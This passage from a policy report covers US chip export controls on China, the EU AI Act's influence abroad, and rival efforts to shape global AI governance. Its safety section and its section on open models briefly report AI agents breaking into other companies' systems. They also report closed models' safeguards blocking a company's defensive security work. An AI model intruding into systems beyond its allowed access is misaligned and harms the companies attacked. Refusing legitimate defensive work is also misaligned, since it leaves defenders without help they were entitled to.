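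China would almost certainly have more computing power without the controls. It once accounted for as much as 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*. Epoch AI (2026) expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A fifth of that would be 4.6 million, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total stock. The comparison is rough, because China's share of revenue may differ from its share of computing power, and Beijing has recently been turning American chips away. But it suggests that the controls have deprived China of far more computing power than smugglers have supplied.

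Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, so the new rule could matter a lot. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too sceptical, since a company could train a model entirely inside one foreign data centre.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch used two methods. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seemed to sell. The methods gave similar estimates, about 530,000 and 700,000, but with very wide ranges, from 290,000 to 1.6 million when combined.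 At the top of that range, most of the AI computing power in China would come from smuggled chips.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions that Epoch counted. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. If the missing 50,000 chips were found in a warehouse outside China, the lower estimates would become more plausible.

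Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, leaving more than $3 billion unexplained.

Smuggling shows that enforcement is weak, but the controls still affect companies that buy smuggled chips. These chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia does not service them, so a Chinese company that relies on them gets less computing power for its money and has more trouble keeping a large cluster running.

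### What can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. The difference in computing power is much greater because each Nvidia chip is more powerful. Huawei's output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting hundreds of chips into one system. Even so, its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre.

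The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Much of Huawei's past production depended on foreign parts it stockpiled or smuggled. Researchers who took apart its best chip of 2025 found processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

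Chinese companies are more optimistic. In August 2025, a Huawei executive said that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim Cunningham (2026) examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. China could build good models on these chips and still be unable to make enough chips for all its companies.

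Some supporters of the controls exaggerate Huawei's weakness. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch's figures for 2026, a thirteenfold increase would be enough, though Huawei is very unlikely to manage that either.

### The chips Beijing refused

Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips for delivery in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz in January. Washington eventually approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in May, Nvidia reported no revenue from H200 sales to China, because Beijing would not approve the purchases.

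A few chips reached China later. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue. It stopped shipping them in November and gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

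An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the H200s in Hong Kong would have added about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026. Beijing gave that up, at least for a time, to protect the market for domestic chips and reduce its dependence on the United States. Weak H200 sales therefore do not show that Chinese companies had enough computing power.

### Have the controls kept American models ahead?

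Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months in data that begin in 2023. The first chip controls came earlier, so the data include no period without them for comparison. American companies also started with more money and experience, which may explain some of the gap.

The best evidence that the controls helped is indirect. China has less computing power than the United States, and computing power speeds up research. Chinese companies have offset part of that disadvantage through distillation and more efficient use of their chips. The controls have probably lengthened the American lead by some months, though nobody has measured how many.

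### Are they worth the cost?

Supporters of the controls want to preserve the American lead for safety and security. David Feith argues in an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that the advantage in chips will matter more as frontier AI benefits from scale. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

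Huang has made the best-known argument against the controls. He said in 2025 that China had about half of the world's AI researchers and offered Nvidia a $50 billion market growing 50% a year. He argued that American technology becomes the world's standard if Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, and that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Trump made a narrower version of this argument on the day the administration announced the rental rule. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said of less advanced chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

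The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports strict controls, replies that Huawei lacks production capacity, not customers, mainly because it cannot get advanced chipmaking machines. It adds that Beijing will create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports this view. But the controls may have helped to convince Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, and Washington's blocking the H20 and then allowing it again a few months later is unlikely to have reassured it. Selling more chips now would probably not change Beijing's mind.

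The controls on chipmaking machines are easier to defend against Huang's argument than the controls on chips. Both give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own versions, but the machine controls also limit what Huawei can make in the meantime. Without them, the chip controls would have protected Huawei from foreign competitors while leaving it able to get the machines it needed to supply the market.

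The lost sales have done Nvidia little harm while it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with very little of it coming from China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rental rule would cut Nvidia's revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that the rule would not affect its total revenue because other buyers were waiting, but that holds only as long as demand exceeds supply.

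The diplomatic harm is harder to measure. China's Foreign Ministry called the rental rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", and its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The rental rule also puts new burdens on five countries whose cooperation the United States needs to catch smugglers.

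If restrictions on rentals push Chinese companies from foreign data centres to domestic ones, the United States will also know less about what they are doing. The owner of a rented chip can see who is using it and cut them off, which nobody can do with a smuggled chip or one made by Huawei. That is a good reason to allow some rentals under close supervision, which BIS could do because it will judge licence applications case by case.

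### Do the controls make AI safer?

The controls mostly change who has advanced AI rather than how dangerous it is. Nvidia says other customers will take the chips that China cannot use, so the world's total computing power hardly falls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rental rule is meant to make it harder for companies from listed countries to train advanced models. The rule does not limit what American companies train. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, and stopping Alibaba from renting chips in Malaysia would not have prevented that.

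Some risks still depend on who has the technology. The controls may delay the Chinese government's access to a model that is very good at hacking, and they make it harder for China's armed forces to use AI on a large scale. They may also benefit people outside the United States, because leading Chinese companies usually release their models' weights. If a shortage of chips delays a dangerous open-weight model by six months, software companies everywhere have six more months to fix the flaws it could exploit.

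That benefit could shrink over time. A company with few chips has a strong reason to find more efficient ways to train and run models. If it publishes those methods, terrorists and criminals will need less computing power too.

The controls' effect on accidents and loss of control depends on whether American companies use their lead to be more cautious, which the controls do not require. Beijing's reaction to the rental rule suggests that the controls also make China more hostile, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, greater hostility can cancel the benefit of a larger lead.

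The AI Diffusion Rule did more to control models themselves. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and its stated goal was to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors", according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). But it did not cover open-weight models, which malicious actors can obtain most easily. BIS abolished the control on weights when it issued the rental rule.

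The new customer checks could eventually be useful for safety, because any government that wanted to limit dangerous training would first need to know who was using large numbers of chips. They now mainly cover who owns the customer and whether it is working for a company from a listed country, so a German company training a dangerous model for itself would pass. BIS could also make safety tests a condition of licences to serve Chinese customers, which would give Chinese developers a reason to make their models safer.

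## Can the European Union still set rules for the world?

The United States can restrict AI chips because American companies design the best ones, whereas the European Union's influence over AI comes mainly from its 450 million consumers. Any company that sells AI to them must follow the EU's AI Act of 2024, and European officials hoped that much of the world would come to follow it too. Several governments have since borrowed parts of the Act, often in a weaker form, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's main rules.

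The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants and AI in medical devices. Most other systems face light rules or none. Lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, as CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) recounts.

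### Two kinds of Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU could spread its standards in two ways, without help from international institutions or other governments.

The de facto effect occurs when companies apply an EU rule everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Many websites around the world ask every visitor to accept cookies, although EU privacy law requires this only for Europeans. The de jure effect occurs when another country writes the rule into its own law. Brazil's 2020 data protection law drew on the EU's GDPR, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025). The first effect can lead to the second, because companies that already follow an EU rule will lobby their own governments against a conflicting one.

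Greenleaf complains in *EU AI Act* that people often use the term "Brussels effect" too loosely. An American company that follows the AI Act when it sells in Paris is only obeying a law that applies to it. The de facto Brussels effect starts when the company gives customers in Texas the same protection.

### Does AI meet Bradford's conditions?

Bradford thinks the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules even outside the EU, requires five things: a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, strict rules, targets that cannot easily move out of the regulators' reach, and products that are too costly to make in different versions for different markets.

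The European market is large, but it matters much more to American companies than to Chinese ones. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that American chatbots receive over 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. Among German companies that use AI, more than 76% rely on American models, 2% on DeepSeek and 1% on Alibaba's Qwen. The threat of losing European customers should therefore worry OpenAI far more than DeepSeek.

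Enforcement is the EU's weakest point. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) counted the EU's regulatory capacity as a reason to expect its AI rules to have a strong effect abroad. When the European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts helps by advising the Commission's AI Office. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in November, which complained that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

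The AI Act is strict, and CERRE calls it the furthest-reaching AI law in the world. But it changes what a company does only where it is stricter than the rules the company already follows at home. The Act's high-risk rules go well beyond American federal law. Its rules on frontier models overlap more with the laws of California and New York, so they probably change American developers' behavior less.

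The Act applies to a developer wherever it has its offices if its AI reaches users in the EU, and in some cases if only the AI's output does. A developer therefore cannot avoid the Act by moving abroad or by training a model in Texas instead of Paris, but it can choose not to sell in Europe, or to sell there later.

Whether a company can offer a separate version of its product in Europe depends on the product. Alex Engler gave two examples in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. LinkedIn's system for recommending job candidates learns from users all over the world, so a change made for Europeans would affect nearly everyone. But a developer that builds a separate CV-screening model for each employer could follow the Act in Germany and ignore it in Canada.

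Frontier models fall in between. Training one is so expensive that no company is likely to train a separate one for Europe, so a rule about training or early testing affects users everywhere. But a company can easily vary filters, labels, features and release dates by country.

### What frontier developers must do

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must:

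- document how the model works and give other companies the information they need to build on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

Some of these duties are lighter for open-source models.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, the American bill on catastrophic risk. Nagrath cites an estimate that 12 developers have probably crossed the EU's threshold, seven of them American and only one European.

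Those developers must also test their models for weaknesses, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect their models from theft and hacking. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. This matters for Chinese companies because they release the weights of so many of their models.

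The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Nagrath objects that such fines could exceed what a company earns from AI, citing Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in 2025 and expected about $13 billion a year from AI. Nagrath quotes the 7% ceiling for banned practices, which would allow a fine of nearly $20 billion. For breaking the rules on general-purpose models, the limit would be about $8.5 billion, which is still a serious threat at two-thirds of Microsoft's AI revenue.

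The Commission used its powers within a month, sending some developers questions about safety and security in late August 2026. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU.

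### What companies did

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted in 2022 that parts of the Act would likely produce both kinds of Brussels effect. They expected companies to apply its high-risk rules abroad for products such as medical devices, legal software and some systems for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The high-risk rules would cover only about 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

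Engler, also writing in 2022, expected a more limited effect. He agreed that manufacturers would probably follow the rules worldwide, since running separate production lines is expensive, but thought foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards. For hiring and education software, he expected a strong effect only on international platforms. He also predicted a visible but minor change in most websites, which would tell all visitors when they were talking to a chatbot.

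Nobody can yet test most of these predictions, because the high-risk rules have not taken effect. The rules on chatbots and deepfakes began to apply only in August 2026. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But China and South Korea also require labels, so a company that labels its images everywhere may be responding to their rules rather than the EU's.

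#### Who signed the code

The best early evidence concerns general-purpose models, which were not in the original proposal. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they obey the law.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that accepted the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of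 Practice* (2025). No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list.

Most leading American developers therefore accepted Europe's code for complying with its rules. Since they usually test a model once and then sell it in many countries, some of the code's safety measures probably benefit Americans too. It is hard to say how much the code added, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing safety policies.

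The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI, and nearly half of those that mentioned the Act had headquarters outside the EU. This is good evidence that foreign companies are paying attention to the Act, but it does not show that they apply it to customers elsewhere. A company can mention a law in its annual report without changing anything it does. Some of these companies may also be legally required to follow the Act, because it binds foreign companies whose AI reaches European users, though Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) describes them as having no such obligation.

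#### Who kept products out of Europe

Some companies have kept products out of Europe, at least for a while. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of its "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Apple delayed some AI features for European iPhones, blaming the EU's competition rules for large platforms. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not release it in the EU until February 2025.

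These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act, because its rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply and Meta's complaint was mainly about privacy law. But they show that companies can split AI products by market more easily than Bradford's theory allows. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that the effect survives, but acknowledges that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by making separate versions of their products for Europe.

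But Apple and OpenAI both brought their products to Europe within months. They were willing to delay their launches there, but the market was too valuable to abandon. Engler's more modest forecast has held up better so far.

### What other countries copied

Four countries show how differently governments have responded to the Act:

| Country | What resembles the AI Act | What differs |
|---|---|---|
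| South Korea (law in force since January 2026) | Extra duties for "high-impact" AI, labels on AI-generated content, local representatives for large foreign companies | No list of banned uses; fines of at most 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Vietnam (law in force since March 2026) | Risk categories, checks on high-risk systems, labels | Combines regulation with state funding for the AI industry |
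| Brazil (bill passed by the Senate in December 2024) | Banned uses, a high-risk category, impact assessments, fines linked to turnover | Would make developers pay for copyrighted works they train on |
| Japan (law in force since 2025) | Very little | No risk categories and no fines; relies on guidance and existing laws |

South Korea's law is structured like the EU's, but its maximum fine is negligible for a company. Its safety rules for the largest models apply at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, instead of the EU's 10²⁵. South Korean officials evidently studied both approaches and took what suited them.

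Brazil's bill is closest to the Act, but the lower house had still not voted on it by the end of 2025. Japan chose a different approach, although it trades heavily with Europe and its companies have to follow the Act when they sell there. Japan's choice is hard to reconcile with ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), which agrees with critics who say the EU imposes its rules abroad by coercion, through conditions on access to its market. If those conditions were enough to coerce a government, Japan should have been among the first to adopt similar rules.

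Other governments began to follow the EU's approach and then retreated. Canada's AI bill, which also had special rules for the riskiest systems, collapsed. Colorado's 2024 law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and companies to assess the impact of high-risk AI. According to Mondaq's *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out*, a draft replacement in March 2026 dropped both requirements. The draft instead gave people rights to be told about automated decisions, correct their data and ask for a human review. Those rights resemble ones in the GDPR, so Colorado may have moved from one European model towards an older one.

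Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act, because it had borrowed from EU law before. But they noted that China had already begun writing its own AI rules and so would have less to borrow. That caution proved right, and China has kept to its own rules for particular uses of AI.

Crum has a better explanation for this pattern than the Brussels effect. Under what political scientists call "experimentalist governance", countries that face the same uncertain problem try different solutions, watch one another and copy selectively. No one sets the rules for everyone, and the EU also learns from others. The theory fits AI better than it fit privacy, because the lawmakers who adopted the GDPR in 2016 knew roughly what harm they wanted to prevent, while the risks of AI are still changing.

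### Pressure from Washington

Under President Biden, the United States broadly supported the EU's aim of making AI safe, but the Trump administration has treated European digital rules as an attack on American companies. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He criticised the EU's laws on privacy and online content and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. China and all the EU's members supported the summit's closing statement, while the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

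Trade threats followed in August 2025, when Trump said he would impose extra tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American companies. The same month, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December, the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral.

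Most of these threats were about digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms, but the AI Act has drawn the same complaint. Nagrath argues that American companies will bear most of the Act's costs because they supply most of Europe's AI, while Chinese companies can spend the money they save on catching up. The first point is right, but the second is weaker. Chinese companies save on compliance mainly because they have hardly any European customers, and they would face the same rules if they won more.

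### Pressure from inside Europe

European companies and politicians also wanted the Act loosened. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. The report called for rolling back parts of the Act to help European industry, even though most of the rules had not yet taken effect. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

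The Commission proposed changes that November. After months of negotiation, the EU adopted them as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", in force since July 27, 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
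| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for hiring, credit, education, policing and similar uses, 16 months later than planned |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, a year later than planned |

European industry probably did more than Washington to bring about the delay. American officials had most reason to dislike the rules on general-purpose models, because American companies build most of those models. The Omnibus did not postpone those rules, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own models, and over AI in the largest online platforms. The delayed rules affect American suppliers, but they also affect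 European makers of lifts and medical equipment. American pressure may still have helped European critics of the Act get a hearing.

### Sensible delay or retreat?

The official reasons for the delay are practical. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities that would supervise those systems were not ready on time. A company making an AI tool for hospitals would have had to comply before it knew how to prove it, and some countries might have had no authority ready to check.

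Supporters of the delay can also point out that the EU kept the Act's structure and added new bans. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls "postponement" an incomplete description for this reason. It adds that companies should not count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready. However, the EU delayed the old dates even though they were fixed too.

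Critics see the EU's changes as a retreat. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* groups them with American and British decisions to delay or abandon AI rules. Mondaq's article on retrenchment calls the pattern across countries too consistent to be a coincidence. CERRE, whose report had support from Amazon and Microsoft, similarly thinks the EU is giving innovation more weight relative to safety and fundamental rights, but it does not disapprove.

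Late standards justify a delay, but they don't explain everything in the Omnibus. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in some products counts as high-risk, and moves most AI in machinery from the Act to separate machinery rules. These changes would have reduced the burden on companies even if every standard had been ready on time.

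The delay also exempts more systems, because the high-risk rules do not apply to most systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the developer later changes the design significantly. If a company starts selling a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet them from the first sale. The delay therefore gives a company with a nearly finished product a reason to release it before the deadline and then change it as little as possible.

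The delay to the EU's AI rules may matter more for its influence abroad than the loosening of them. Companies cannot extend a European practice to other markets until they have adopted it in Europe, and foreign lawmakers cannot learn from enforcement that has not happened. South Korea's rules for high-impact AI took effect almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules will. South Korea has postponed fines for at least a year, but other governments will still be able to see how such a law works in practice there before they can in the EU.

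## Who shapes the rules of other countries and international bodies?

Most countries have no frontier AI company and no market large enough to make foreign companies redesign their products. They still need rules for AI, and the United States, China and the EU all want to influence those rules. Some governments copy parts of EU law. A country can also take on foreign rules less directly, by buying foreign chips and models, joining an international organisation or adopting a technical standard.

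### Four ways the contest could turn out

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses whether to comply or evade the rules. The government can then tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds this too burdensome can leave, as Google and Meta did in China rather than accept its censorship.

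When many countries play this game at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local regimes | Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion, and companies still sell across borders | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| Harmonisation | Governments align their rules through treaties, mutual recognition or coordination | Reviews of company mergers, which became more alike with help from the OECD |
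| Imposition by one power | Companies apply the strictest large market's rule everywhere | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them |
| Fragmentation | Each country insists on its own regime, and companies build separate products or abandon markets | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

According to *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), governments have to choose between two risks, arbitrage and fragmentation. In arbitrage, companies exploit the differences between countries' rules. Suppose country A requires safety tests and country B does not. A developer could skip the tests and serve A's users from B. If A ignores this, its rule protects few people. If A blocks the service, the rule works, but A's citizens lose a product and the developer loses customers. If every country blocked services this way, the result would be fragmentation.

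Two countries with the same rule avoid both problems. The article therefore predicts some harmonisation within clubs of countries with similar interests, although the high stakes may push governments towards isolation instead.

In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues predicted "strategic fragmentation", in which governments would insist on their own rules in the areas they cared about most, such as computing power and training data, and cooperate where they benefited. Part of their evidence was the proposed moratorium on American state AI laws, which the Senate then removed, but the prediction has held up fairly well. The United States has tightened its chip controls, China has drafted limits on exporting models, and each has founded a club of countries. However, the four outcomes in their model don't describe these clubs very well, because the clubs are mostly about access to technology and secure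 supplies, and some countries belong to both.

Lancieri and colleagues worry most about a form of harmonisation in which companies might persuade governments everywhere to keep their rules weak. This would harm the public, while companies would no longer need to seek out countries with weaker rules or deal with rules that differ between countries.

### What the three powers propose

*Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence* (Mokry and Gurol, 2024) compares how China, the United States and the EU talk about global AI rules. It uses frame analysis, which examines how a speaker defines a problem and which solutions that definition favours. For example, a government that describes AI as a question of unequal access will naturally propose training and technology transfers, while one that describes it as a threat to rights will propose legal limits.

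All three powers felt they had to compete to lead on regulation, and they produced a flurry of proposals. Concrete ideas for coordinating their rules seemed secondary. The three had only recently begun to explain why global regulation was necessary at all. Mokry and Gurol conclude that global AI regulation has become a tool for pursuing power, which could further fragment international institutions.

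Frame analysis is good evidence of how governments present their proposals but weaker evidence of their motives. A government could sincerely want safer AI and also want credit for leading the effort. But if coordination had been the main aim, the proposals would probably contain more detail about how to achieve it.

### Exporting AI itself

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government supports selected packages with financing and diplomacy. A foreign government can buy a package without changing its laws, but it comes to depend on decisions in Washington because the sellers must follow American export controls.

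Foreign customers saw the risk of such dependence in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's restrictions led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites Kerry's separate argument that this episode badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. An eighteen-day outage is a nuisance for most businesses, but a ministry would probably take it into account when choosing a supplier for ten years.

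China's most successful AI export is its open-weight models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, and argues that this popularity strengthens Beijing's bid to set international norms. It says China's AI diplomacy would have little influence without impressive models.

That plausibly explains why governments listen to China, but downloading a model does not commit anyone to Chinese rules. A company in Kenya can retrain Qwen, remove its political restrictions and run it without contacting Alibaba. A model's default behaviour, including which questions it refuses, does spread with the model and remains unless users change it.

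Open models also give China an argument about fairness, which some people outside China make for it. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer. In September he told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Delangue has an interest in this view because his company depends on open models, but his example shows that restricting access can hinder defenders.

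Beijing could weaken its own position by limiting foreign access to the weights of Chinese AI models, which would make future models less attractive abroad. Before China published its draft export controls in October, its agencies had reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights at all.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

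Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members:

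| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 16 | China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

A Chinese research centre estimates that these countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population, though China accounts for much of the population. Xinhua reported that by November 9 the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Russia accepted the agreement through a government decree that took effect on November 26, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru.

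No G7 or EU country joined Waico at the start, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. India also stayed out, Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reports. Beijing has kept inviting them. It asked the European Commission to join, according to a Brussels newsletter cited by the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the United States would also be welcome, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

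#### What members agree to

A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The organisation's three priorities are helping poorer countries build AI skills, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work. Its principles include respect for national sovereignty. Neither SESEC's account of the agreement nor the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions a duty for members to change their AI laws. The agreement therefore appears to create an organisation without giving it power over its members' rules.

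The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy is more demanding because countries that ratify it accept legal obligations about how they govern AI. The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026. Canada, Japan and Georgia had signed but not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Georgia also belongs to WAICO, so at least one government sees no conflict between joining WAICO and signing the convention.

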